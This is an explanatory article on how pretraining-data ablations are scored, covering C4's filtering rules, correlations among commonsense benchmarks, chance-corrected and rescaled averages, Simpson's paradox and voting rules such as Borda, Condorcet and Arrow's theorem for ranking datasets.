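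They traced the lead by applying C4's rules to the same snapshot, some of them one at a time. The largest gain on HellaSwag came from a rule that deletes every line that doesn't end in a full stop or other closing punctuation. Menus, headings, button labels and lists of keywords rarely end that way, so the rule leaves mostly complete sentences. A model trained on more continuous prose gets more practice at continuing a passage, which is what HellaSwag tests.

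C4's other rules combined did better than the punctuation rule alone. They include dropping very short pages and pages that contain a curly bracket, which is usually a sign of stray code. All the rules together matched C4's score on HellaSwag.

The punctuation rule also deleted about 30% of all tokens, which the team thought was too much. They kept the other rules and replaced this one with a milder version that drops a page only if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, which removed about 10% of tokens. After the team added two filters of its own, FineWeb overtook C4 on the aggregate score.

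### Benchmarks that compete within one category

The benchmarks so far fall roughly into school knowledge and everyday common sense. If each group tested a single ability, data that raised one score in a group would usually raise the others. *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) checked this on 20 benchmarks, divided into commonsense reasoning, science, inference (whether one sentence follows from another) and semantic understanding (for example, whether two sentences mean the same thing).

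They trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of data. Each mixture was 65%, 45% or 25% web text from RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu or DCLM, and the rest was code and curated sources such as Wikipedia. For each pair of benchmarks in a category, they calculated the correlation between the two scores across the nine mixtures. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one falls whenever the other rises.

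After pretraining, the average correlation between scores on the science benchmarks was positive, at 0.24 for the smaller models and 0.50 for the larger ones. It was negative at both sizes among the commonsense benchmarks and among the semantic ones. A mixture that raised one score in these two groups often lowered others in the same group, and Fan and colleagues warn against taking a better HellaSwag score as a sign of better common sense in general. WinoGrande stood out, with a mean correlation of −0.18 with the other commonsense benchmarks at 240 million parameters.

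These averages look small partly because seven scores cannot all move in opposite directions. The average correlation over the 21 pairs of seven benchmarks cannot be lower than −1/6, or about −0.17, so a category can contain pairs with strong negative correlations and still have an average close to zero.

As the share of program code in the mixture grew, scores on HellaSwag and PIQA fell, while scores on SocialIQA, CommonsenseQA and BoolQ tended to rise. Fan and colleagues suggest that code contains no descriptions of the physical world but may help with more abstract reasoning. Their experiment can't confirm this, because every increase in code came with less web text and more curated text. Scores on HellaSwag and PIQA could also have fallen because the mixture contained less web text.

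### How far nine mixtures can go

Nine mixtures are very few for estimating a correlation. A single correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and one of −0.18 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.75 to +0.55. The WinoGrande figure is steadier because it averages six correlations, but all six use the same nine WinoGrande scores.

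The nine mixtures also have limited variety, since they combine only three web sources with three sets of proportions. The RefinedWeb mixtures take their code from one collection and the other six take theirs from another, so a difference between RefinedWeb and the other web sources could be partly due to the code. Fan and colleagues call the nine a sparse sample of the possible mixtures.

In the experiments by Wettig and colleagues, WinoGrande scores ranged only from 56.1% to 58.8% across the four columns above, where guessing gives 50%. With 1,267 questions, luck alone can move a score by a point or two. If changing the training data barely changes a benchmark's score, its correlations with other benchmarks will be close to zero whatever it measures.

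### Is "commonsense" one ability?

Larger models trained on data that differs more show this more clearly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selected web pages for their similarity to the practice questions of one benchmark at a time. It kept the closest 10%, by token count, of a 24-trillion-token collection and trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens of each selection. Each row below is one model.

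| Pages chosen to resemble | MMLU | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | PIQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0 | 78.6 | 50.8 | 74.1 | 69.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 48.1 | 81.1 | 58.4 | 81.0 | 66.4 |
| HellaSwag | 28.7 | 74.1 | 61.5 | 82.0 | 69.0 |
| PIQA | 27.0 | 75.3 | 60.5 | 82.6 | 66.8 |
| WinoGrande | 27.7 | 69.2 | 59.8 | 81.1 | 72.2 |

Each benchmark except LAMBADA did best with the pages chosen for it. Pages chosen for HellaSwag were nearly as good for PIQA, and vice versa, but neither set helped WinoGrande more than pages chosen for MMLU did. WinoGrande was most closely linked to LAMBADA, which tests predicting a word from a long passage. Pages chosen for LAMBADA gave a WinoGrande score of 70.6%, and pages chosen for WinoGrande gave the best LAMBADA score of any selection, 75.7%. Both tests depend on keeping track of who or what a passage is about.

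Researchers also disagree on how to classify WinoGrande. Fan and colleagues put it under commonsense, but they put WSC, the older and smaller set of pronoun puzzles that WinoGrande is modelled on, under semantic understanding. The 2025 study of targeted pages groups WinoGrande with LAMBADA as a test of language understanding.

The evidence suggests that "commonsense" describes questions people find easy rather than a single ability that training data can raise or lower. HellaSwag and PIQA both seem to depend on practical, how-to text. CommonsenseQA scores often rise and fall with scores on the school benchmarks, as they did when the FineWeb-Edu threshold rose from 2 to 3, and its questions about everyday concepts resemble a vocabulary quiz. The label is still somewhat useful for comparing models of different sizes, because larger models tend to improve on all these tests at once.

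An average over the category can therefore hide most of a filter's effect. In the experiments by Wettig and colleagues, the FineWeb-Edu filter lowered the mean of the five everyday benchmarks (HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande, CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA) only from 58.8 to 58.3, but the changes in individual scores ranged from −2.0 points on SocialIQA to +1.6 on WinoGrande.

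## What averaging normalised accuracy does to a ranking

Researchers who average scores across a whole benchmark suite usually correct each score for guessing first, by computing (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance). If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*) × chance, and solving for *k* gives this formula. Real models don't fit this description exactly, since they can rule out one wrong answer or lean towards a certain kind of answer, but the formula makes a single score easier to read.

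Its effect on a comparison is easy to derive. The formula subtracts the same chance level from the scores of model A and model B, so chance drops out of the difference between them:

corrected lead of A over B = (accuracy of A − accuracy of B) / (1 − chance)

When two training sets are compared on average normalised accuracy, the subtraction of chance cancels, so each benchmark's raw accuracy is weighted by 1 / (1 − chance). The weight is 2 for PIQA, which has two answer choices, 1.33 for MMLU, which has four, and 1.25 for CommonsenseQA, which has five. One point on PIQA therefore counts as much as 1.5 points on MMLU. This difference in weight can change which training data ranks first.

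| | A | B | Ahead | Weight | Weighted lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 78.0 | 76.0 | A by 2.0 | 2 | A by 4.0 |
| MMLU | 33.0 | 35.5 | B by 2.5 | 1.33 | B by 3.3 |
| *Plain mean* | 55.50 | 55.75 | B | | |
| *Chance-corrected mean* | 33.3 | 33.0 | A | | |

The same weights explain why the winner changed on the SmolLM2 suite of MMLU, OpenBookQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. FineWeb-Edu leads DCLM by a total of 0.9 points on the first three, and DCLM leads by 0.7 on PIQA. The correction raises those leads to 1.2 and 1.4, which puts DCLM ahead overall.

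### Why no weighting removes a reversal

Call A's lead over B on each benchmark *d*, with a negative value where B is ahead. A weighted mean puts A first when this sum is above zero:

*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ

If A leads B on every benchmark, A ranks first under any positive weights, because every benchmark adds to its lead in the weighted sum. If B leads on even one benchmark, a large enough weight on that benchmark puts B first. When every other benchmark has a weight of 1, any weight greater than the sum of A's leads divided by B's lead is enough.

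In the invented case, let *p* be PIQA's share of the total weight. A comes first when 2.0*p* is greater than 2.5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 55.6%. The plain mean gives PIQA 50% of the weight, so B comes first. The chance-corrected mean gives it 60%, so A comes first. Correcting for chance is one of many ways to set the weights, and B is still ahead on MMLU after the correction.

The weights matter less when one model wins almost everywhere. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) tried 100,000 random weightings of the questions inside single benchmarks. On ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the top two models swapped places under about half the weightings. On CNN/Daily Mail, where models summarise news articles, fewer than 0.01% of the weightings reversed the order of a pair of models.

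Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, tested how the weight given to each benchmark affects the ranking on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models by their average score on six benchmarks. Random weights changed the top model 38% of the time. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st of 4,576 models on MATH, a set of competition maths problems.

### Weights that nobody chose

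Although the formula weights benchmarks equally, those with a wider spread of scores move the average more. In the experiments by Wettig and colleagues, scores across the four versions of the data spanned 10.0 points on ARC-Easy and 2.7 on WinoGrande. The chance correction reduces the ratio between these ranges from 3.7 to 2.5, so ARC-Easy still has much more influence on the average.

Overlap between benchmarks also gives some skills extra weight. A suite that lists ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and MMLU separately counts school knowledge four times. Sha and Zhao found that two of the leaderboard's six benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank models almost identically (correlation 0.96), so the average counts nearly the same thing twice. They also estimated that the six scores vary in 1.7 independent directions, on a scale from 1 to 6.

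One remedy for overlap is to average scores within categories, then average the category results. Alrashed and Orabona (2025) did this in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, which compared pretraining data for Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. They corrected each score for chance and grouped the benchmarks into four categories (general knowledge, reading comprehension, reasoning and language understanding). Their Arabic suite has 16 benchmarks, seven for reading and three in each other category, so reading counts for 44% of a plain average but 25% of the category average.

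The task mean and the category mean can rank two datasets differently. Suppose dataset A is 2 corrected points ahead of dataset B on all seven reading benchmarks, and B is 1 point ahead on the other nine, which make up three categories. A's task mean is then higher by (14 − 9) / 16 = 0.31 points, but B's category mean is higher by (3 − 2) / 4 = 0.25 points.

The chance correction then multiplies these weights. In the Arabic suite, one point of raw score on PIQA counts 4.7 times as much as one point on MLQA, a reading test in which the model writes out its answer. This is because PIQA shares its category with two other benchmarks while MLQA shares its category with six, and because guessing scores 50% on PIQA and 0% on MLQA.

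Category means also depend on how someone groups the tasks. Translations of COPA, a test of cause and effect, count as reading comprehension in the Turkish suite and as reasoning in the Hindi suite. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) found that task means and category means performed similarly. It compared them on 26 models with 2 billion parameters, which differed only in their training data and covered four languages. The criteria included how steadily each score tracked progress in training. Task means did better in 56% of the direct comparisons and category means in 44%.

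Relative gains in chance-corrected averages need care, because subtracting chance shrinks the base and so inflates the percentage. On MMLU, where chance is 25%, a rise from 33% to 36% is a gain of 9% before the correction and 37.5% after it. Alrashed and Orabona report a 4.5% improvement for their best Arabic dataset over the strongest existing one, but the scores were 0.161 and 0.154, a gap of 0.7 points.

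### Pooled questions and Simpson's paradox

A tester can also ignore the boundaries between benchmarks and divide all correct answers by all questions. This weights each benchmark by its size, so MMLU's 14,042 questions would count 28 times as much as OpenBookQA's 500. If two models answered different numbers of questions, the one that is more accurate on every benchmark can even get the lower overall score.

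| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 620 of 1,000 (62.0%) | 6,000 of 10,000 (60.0%) |
| MMLU | 5,180 of 14,000 (37.0%) | 350 of 1,000 (35.0%) |
| *Mean of the two* | 49.5% | 47.5% |
| *Pooled* | 5,800 of 15,000 (38.7%) | 6,350 of 11,000 (57.7%) |

A is ahead on both benchmarks and 19 points behind on the pooled score. This is Simpson's paradox, which *Can you Trust the Trend?* (Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman, 2018) describes as a trend in combined data that differs from, or even reverses, the trend in its subgroups. A's pooled score comes mostly from MMLU, which is hard, and B's comes mostly from HellaSwag. The earlier argument about weights still holds when the benchmarks are weighted the same way for both models. A tester could produce such a table by capping the number of questions per benchmark differently for the two models, or by pooling results from a run that crashed partway.

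If two models answer the same questions, the one with higher accuracy on every benchmark also has higher pooled accuracy, because pooled accuracy is a weighted mean of the benchmark accuracies with the same weights for both models. This is not guaranteed for measures such as F1, which don't add up question by question. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) points out that a model can have a higher average score per example than another model but a lower score when the same measure is computed once over the whole dataset.

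Sha and Zhao found a form of the paradox that matters for choosing data. Across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, scores on MATH and on MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories, have a correlation of about 0.5, but within a selected group of 188 models the correlation is −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute the difference to model size, since larger models tend to do better on both.

Benchmarks that seem to agree on a public leaderboard may therefore be negatively correlated among models of similar size, and a data ablation compares models of exactly one size. When two benchmarks are negatively correlated, no average can represent both well. If their correlation is ρ, no single score can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ) / 2) with both. For these two benchmarks, that limit is 0.42.

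### What DCLM's aggregate counts

Li and colleagues call chance-corrected accuracy "centered accuracy". Their main aggregate, CORE, is the mean centered accuracy over 22 tasks that give a steady signal even for small models. A second aggregate, EXTENDED, covers all 53 of their tasks. CORE is still in use. In January 2026, nanochat, an open project for training small chat models cheaply, recorded a CORE of 0.259 for a three-hour training run.

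The weights follow from the tasks' chance levels, which are listed in a copy of the task table that the Hugging Face user jinxu88 uploaded.

| Benchmark | Chance level | Times in CORE | Total weight of one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 2 | 2.67 |
| BoolQ | 62% | 1 | 2.63 |
| PIQA, WinoGrande, COPA | 50% | 1 each | 2.00 each |
| ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA | 25% | 1 each | 1.33 each |
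| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 1 | 1.25 |
| LAMBADA | 0% | 1 | 1.00 |
| MMLU | 25% | 0 | 0 |

Li and colleagues report MMLU separately, so it has no weight in CORE. HellaSwag appears twice, once with no solved examples in the prompt and once with ten. The repeat can add very little. In one nanochat training run, the model scored 0.2598 and 0.2595 on the two versions (sampathchanda, 2025, *Base model evaluation*).

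A single question in a small task can have a large effect on a mean like this. One task, which tests whether a model can copy out words in a requested pattern, has 32 questions, and sampathchanda's model answered one correctly, scoring 0.0312. That answer raised CORE as much as 635 correct answers would have on the largest task, which has 20,321 questions about facts from Wikidata.

The chance level is a judgement. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, so random guessing would score 50%, but the table uses 62%, presumably because about that share of the answers are "yes". Using 50% would reduce BoolQ's weight from 2.63 to 2. A forum post by ekurtic, *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, raised a similar problem with the Open LLM Leaderboard, which subtracted 10% for chance as if every MMLU-Pro question had ten answer options. About 17% of the questions have fewer, so guessing scores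 more than 10%.

CORE and EXTENDED sometimes favour different choices.

| Choice | Option | CORE | EXTENDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset | RedPajama | 35.3 | 18.2 |
| | Dolma-V1 | 35.0 | 18.4 |
| Program that extracts text from pages | trafilatura | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| | resiliparse | 24.1 | 13.4 |
| Input to the quality classifier | Words and word pairs | 41.0 | 21.4 |
| | Words only | 40.0 | 22.1 |

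None of these gaps exceeds one point, and luck may explain some of the reversals. Li and colleagues kept the classifier that also uses word pairs, which scored higher on CORE. A team using EXTENDED would have had reason to leave word pairs out.

### Rescaling against the other models

Two common formulas try to stop widely spread benchmarks from dominating:

z-score = (score − mean of all models) / standard deviation of all models

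min-max score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

As with chance, the subtracted term cancels when comparing two models, so each benchmark has a weight of 1 divided by the spread. But this weight depends on which other models are in the comparison, so adding a model can change the order of two that were already there. In this invented example, model D is poor at HellaSwag.

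| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | Mean min-max score without D | Mean min-max score with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 58 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| B | 35 | 62 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| C | 30 | 56 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| D | 34 | 36 | | 0.25 |

Without D, the HellaSwag scores span 6 points, and B's 4-point lead over A normalises to 0.67. Adding D widens the span to 26 points and reduces that lead to 0.15, while A's 3-point lead on MMLU stays at 0.38. A therefore overtakes B, although neither model has changed. The order also flips with z-scores. B has the higher plain mean with or without D, 48.5 to 48.0.

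Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, used z-scores to choose data for fine-tuning agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. They compared 95 sources of training tasks on three benchmarks. The choice of source changed scores by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs, and by about 10 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where they work at a command line. These sources came second, third and fourth:

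| Source | SWE-bench Verified | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Plain mean | Mean z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange SuperUser | 13.33 | 16.68 | 10.86 | 13.62 | +1.51 |
| StackExchange Tezos | 16.33 | 16.94 | 9.36 | 14.21 | +1.45 |
| IssueTasks | 24.00 | 16.44 | 6.74 | 15.73 | +1.37 |

The plain mean ranks the three in the opposite order from the z-scores. IssueTasks has a high plain mean because of its SWE-bench Verified score, while the z-scores give more weight to SuperUser's 4-point lead on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The order mattered little to Raoof and colleagues, who got their best result by mixing the top four sources, but it would have mattered to a team that used only the top two.

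When the scores on a benchmark are close together, much of the difference between them may be luck, and dividing by their small spread to equalise it with other benchmarks magnifies that luck. This may be why z-scores and min-max scores did clearly worse than either chance-corrected or raw accuracy in the tests by Qian and colleagues. When they scored models by the probability given to the right answer instead of by accuracy, the choice of rescaling made almost no difference.

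A developer can keep each benchmark's weight in the average stable by fixing the reference points. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sets a lower and an upper reference score for each benchmark and rescales every result between them. Chance correction is the special case in which the lower reference is the score expected from guessing and the upper is a perfect score. Beam's developers replaced the upper references as stronger models appeared, and they warn that aggregates are directly comparable only when they use the same references.

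### Scores below chance

A corrected score is negative when a model does worse than guessing. Qian and colleagues clip negative scores, meaning they replace them with zero, as does the code in Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* for the Open LLM Leaderboard. Beam's developers do not clip them.

Clipping normalised scores at zero does more than reweight the benchmarks, because it discards how far a model falls below chance. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives an example meant to show the benefit of correcting for chance. Model A scores 0 on a test where it must write the answer and 52 on a test with two options. Model B scores 10 and 40. A leads on the plain means, 26 to 25. After correction for chance without clipping, A scores 0 and 4 and B scores 10 and −20, so A's lead grows, with a mean of 2 against −5. B moves ahead, with a mean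 of 5 against 2, only when its −20 is clipped to zero.

Hugging Face justifies clipping by arguing that a score of 40% on a two-option test is an unlucky guess. That is plausible for a test with 30 questions but not for PIQA, which has 1,838, because guessing on a test that long almost always scores within 4 points of 50%. A PIQA score as low as 40% usually means that the model systematically prefers the wrong kind of answer.

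In Sampathchanda's results, the model's corrected score on BoolQ was −0.52. Its accuracy before the correction was about 42%, close to the 38% that a model would get by always answering "no". Its CORE was 0.198, but would have been 0.221 with the BoolQ score clipped to zero. That difference is as large as many of the differences between datasets.

Clipping also raises the average score of models that guess at random. On a test with 500 four-choice questions, guessing gives corrected scores that average 0, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. Setting the negative scores to 0 raises that average to about 1 point.

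### What averages do well

Averaging across benchmarks reduces noise. An OpenBookQA score of about 42% has a standard error of about 2.2 points from the sampling of the test's 500 questions. The same calculation gives about 0.5 points for the plain mean of the six benchmarks in the SmolLM2 ablations. Averaging helps less with noise that affects every benchmark at once, such as an unlucky random initialisation.

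The formula often matters little when the models' scores are far apart. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how well models handle long documents, combines three category scores with a harmonic mean, which a single weak score lowers more than it would an arithmetic mean. Switching to an arithmetic or geometric mean moved none of its 26 models by more than three places. The candidates in a data ablation tend to score much closer together, and there may be so few of them that three places span the whole ranking.

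An average also gives developers a single ranking, which they need because they can train the final model on only one dataset or mix. A table in which each candidate wins three benchmarks doesn't settle which to use. Somebody has to decide how many points on MMLU a point on PIQA is worth, and publishing the average's weights lets others dispute that decision. Rank-based methods don't require comparing points across benchmarks, but somebody still has to decide how much each benchmark counts. Setting the weights before the results come in keeps a team from choosing weights that favour its own dataset.

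## Combining benchmarks by ranks and votes

Voting methods treat each benchmark as a voter that ranks the datasets from best to worst. They combine the rankings without using the scores, which avoids weighing points on one benchmark against points on another. The methods come from social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision.

### Mean rank and win rate

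Mean rank is the average of a dataset's ranks on the benchmarks, so lower is better. In the SmolLM2 ablations, Ben Allal and colleagues compared FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and two mixes of them, which ranked as follows.

| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu | 60/40 mix | 40/60 mix | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| ARC | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
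| CommonsenseQA | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| PIQA | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| *Mean rank* | 2.42 | 2.08 | 3.33 | 2.17 |

FineWeb-Edu and the 60/40 mix tie for first on OpenBookQA, so each gets a rank of 1.5. The 60/40 mix comes first on mean rank, as it does on the plain mean score. FineWeb-Edu's mean score is 0.05 points higher than DCLM's, but DCLM has the better mean rank.

Win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a dataset wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Each dataset here meets three others on six benchmarks, which makes 18 comparisons. The 60/40 mix wins 11.5 of them (64%), DCLM 11 (61%), FineWeb-Edu 9.5 (53%) and the 40/60 mix 4 (22%). The order is the same as for mean rank, and always will be, because with *n* datasets

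win rate = (*n* − mean rank) / (*n* − 1)

The Borda count, an election method that gives points for each place, also produces this order. The order can depend on how ties are counted, though. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) defines win rate so that a tie counts for neither side. By that definition, the 60/40 mix and DCLM share first place, with 11 wins each.

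### Irrelevant alternatives

If the comparison included only FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, their mean ranks would be equal, because each wins three benchmarks. DCLM leads only because the mixes are ranked too. The 40/60 mix beats FineWeb-Edu on two benchmarks and DCLM on one. The 60/40 mix beats each of them on three and also ties with FineWeb-Edu on OpenBookQA. Counting the tie as half a place, the mixes lower FineWeb-Edu by 1.5 more places than DCLM across the six benchmarks, which accounts for the whole 0.25 gap in mean rank.

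Here, mean rank violates a principle that social choice theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This principle requires the order of A and B to depend only on how each voter compares the two, regardless of the other candidates.

A different extra candidate would have helped FineWeb-Edu. Suppose the team had also tested a slightly worse version of FineWeb-Edu that scored half a point lower on every benchmark. FineWeb-Edu would beat this version on all six benchmarks and keep its mean rank of 2.42. DCLM would lose to the worse version on MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA, and its mean rank would worsen from 2.17 to 2.67. FineWeb-Edu would then rank ahead of DCLM, although neither dataset's scores had changed. This is a practical problem for data research because teams often test several versions of their own recipe alongside a rival's dataset, and the weaker versions can push the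 rival down the table.

HELM, a Stanford suite, originally ranked language models by mean win rate. Zhang and Hardt ranked the top fifth of its models among themselves, and when they added lower-ranked models, some of the leaders changed places.

Adding a dataset to the comparison does not change how a plain average orders the others, because their scores stay the same. But a plain average is sensitive to changes that would leave ranks alone. Replacing a share of one benchmark's answers with random ones should keep the models in the same order on it, but it shrinks the gaps between them and so reduces the benchmark's influence on the average. Zhang and Hardt measured how far changes of both kinds could move the final ranking, using seven suites that average scores and eleven that combine ranks. The more differently a suite's tasks ranked the models, the less stable its final ranking was.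 Suites for data ablations combine tests of school knowledge and everyday common sense, which often rank models differently, so their final rankings are likely to be among the less stable.

### Majority votes and cycles

Pairwise majority compares two datasets at a time, and the one that scores higher on more benchmarks wins. No third dataset can affect the result, so the method avoids the problem of irrelevant alternatives. A dataset that beats every other one in these comparisons is called the Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied such votes in the 1780s.

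The SmolLM2 table has no Condorcet winner. The 60/40 mix beats FineWeb-Edu by 3 benchmarks to 2, with one tie, and the 40/60 mix by 5 to 1, but it ties with DCLM at 3 to 3. It would be the Condorcet winner if it matched DCLM on HellaSwag, where it trails 62.2 to 62.3.

Pairwise majority has a worse failing than ties. In this invented example, each dataset wins one benchmark.

| | A | B | C | Order |
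|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 36 | 34 | 32 | A, B, C |
| HellaSwag | 56 | 62 | 59 | B, C, A |
| WinoGrande | 58 | 56 | 60 | C, A, B |

Dataset A beats B on MMLU and WinoGrande, B beats C on MMLU and HellaSwag, and C beats A on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Each dataset loses to another by 2 to 1, so the votes form a cycle and no dataset is best. All three also tie with a mean rank of 2. The plain mean of the scores puts B first with 50.7, followed by C with 50.3 and A with 50.0.

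Real training data can produce such a cycle. The 2025 study that selected web pages to resemble one benchmark at a time compared the resulting models on MMLU, ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. The model trained on ARC-like pages beats the one trained on MMLU-like pages on three of the five benchmarks. The MMLU-like pages beat the HellaSwag-like pages on three of the five, and the HellaSwag-like pages beat the ARC-like pages on three of the five. Each of the five selections loses to at least one other. The study made its selections as different as possible, so cycles should be rarer among ordinary candidates.

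Public leaderboards seem more likely to have a Condorcet winner. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) found one among 22 models on MMLU's 57 subjects, and another among 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. But a leaderboard includes models of very different strength, so the strongest can win on nearly every task. A data ablation is less likely to have such a clear winner.

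### Arrow's theorem

Mean rank and pairwise majority fail in different ways, and no cleverer rule can avoid every such failure. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least three candidates and two voters, no method of turning rankings into one overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Its result is always a consistent ranking, without cycles.
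- If every voter puts A above B, A finishes above B.
- The order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B.
- No single voter decides every comparison.

Mean rank breaks the fourth condition, and pairwise majority breaks the second. Both meet the third, because a dataset that wins on every benchmark also wins under either method. Ranking datasets by MMLU alone meets the first four conditions but breaks the fifth, because it makes MMLU a dictator.

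The theorem doesn't apply to averages of accuracy because they use the scores as well as the order. But Zhang and Hardt note that even when benchmarks share a scale, a point can be harder to gain on some than on others, so an average favors progress on the easier ones.

### The benchmark lottery and the case for voting

Machine-learning researchers turned to voting rules partly because averages had proved so dependent on the choice of tasks. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argued that a method may look best merely because it suits the tasks its field has adopted. They compared 55 models, which differed mainly in architecture, on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tasks. When they averaged the scores over each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first in at least one set. The 70 sets produced almost 60 different top-three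 rankings.

In *What are the best systems?*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing the average with a Kemeny consensus, the ranking that disagrees least with the voters. Each time a voter orders a pair of candidates the other way, that counts as one disagreement. Finding the consensus exactly is very slow when there are many candidates, so they approximated it by adding up ranks. A data ablation often has few enough candidates to find it exactly. Four datasets have only 24 possible orders. On the SmolLM2 scores, three of these tie for the fewest disagreements. All three put the 60/40 mix above FineWeb-Edu and the 40/60 mix last, but DCLM can come first, second or third.

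Colombo and colleagues tested their method on simulated scores for 20 systems on 20 tasks, and corrupted some tasks by reversing the systems' true order. The plain average put more than three quarters of the pairs of systems in the wrong order once two to five tasks were corrupt, depending on how clearly the systems differed. A method that ranked the systems on each question, then combined the ranks within and across tasks, did not do this badly until 10 or 11 tasks were corrupt. The simulation put averages at a disadvantage because the corrupt tasks spread the systems' scores at least as widely as the sound ones did. In a real data ablation, accuracy must fall between 0% and 100%, so one bad benchmark has less room to dominate the average.

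Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *VOTE'N'RANK*, collected eight voting rules and applied them to public leaderboards. On GLUE, every rule they tried ranked the same system first as the average did, though the human baseline rose by up to 13 places when they changed the rule. On SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, three rules ranked a different system first than the average did.

Six of their rules give the following results on the SmolLM2 scores.

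| Rule | What it rewards | Order of the datasets |
|---|---|---|
| *Plain mean, for comparison* | Points | 60/40 mix, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM, 40/60 mix |
| Borda | Every place gained, equally | 60/40 mix, DCLM, FineWeb-Edu, 40/60 mix |
| Plurality | First places only | DCLM, FineWeb-Edu, 60/40 mix, 40/60 mix |
| Dowdall | 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, 1/4 for fourth | DCLM, FineWeb-Edu, 60/40 mix, 40/60 mix |
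| Threshold | Fewest last places | 60/40 mix, DCLM, FineWeb-Edu, 40/60 mix |
| Copeland | Opponents beaten minus opponents lost to | 60/40 mix, DCLM, FineWeb-Edu, 40/60 mix |
| Minimax | Mildest worst defeat | 60/40 mix and DCLM tied, FineWeb-Edu, 40/60 mix |

FineWeb-Edu ranks above DCLM only under the plain mean. The 60/40 mix is first or joint first under four of the six voting rules, but third under plurality and Dowdall, which favour datasets that excel on some benchmarks over one that does fairly well on all of them. Choosing a voting rule, like choosing weights, is therefore a judgement about what makes a dataset good.

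Rofin and colleagues also measured how often adding a new system changed the order of those already on the leaderboard. As they grew the GLUE leaderboard from two systems to 30, this happened about eight times under Borda, nine under Dowdall and three under Copeland or minimax. It never happened under the plain mean. Plurality changed the order less often than Borda, but it left 25 of the 30 systems tied.

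### When majority voting gives a consistent ranking

Arrow's first condition requires a method to work for every possible combination of rankings. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks do not produce every combination, and that majority voting works if the rankings have enough structure. It describes three kinds of structure that are sufficient.

The best-known condition is single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if the candidates can be lined up so that each voter has one favourite spot on the line and likes candidates less the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then always gives a consistent ranking. Group separability has the same effect. It requires that any three or more candidates can be split into two groups so that each voter ranks all of one group above all of the other, though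 voters may disagree about which group is better. The strictest condition is that no two voters disagree about more than one pair of candidates.

The voters in *Beyond Arrow* are mostly measures of accuracy, speed and output length for models tested on one MMLU subject, although the theory also allows benchmarks as voters. Across almost 200,000 combinations of subject, models and measures, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. With three accuracy measures, the ranking was always consistent, because they measure nearly the same thing. With one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures, it was consistent 81% of the time. Single-peakedness became rarer as the number of models grew. With three measures, it held in 93% of cases with three models and 23% with nine.

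Benchmark scores can fail to be single-peaked even when a data ablation varies only one setting, as many do. The SmolLM2 ablations vary the share of DCLM, from 0% to 40%, 60% and 100%. Single-peakedness would require each benchmark to have one best share, with scores falling on either side of it. MMLU and CommonsenseQA fit this pattern, but on the other four benchmarks the score drops at 60% and rises again for pure DCLM. The rise on ARC is only 0.3 points, so noise alone could have broken the pattern there. No other order of the candidates works either, because FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and the 40/60 mix each come last among the three on at least one benchmark.

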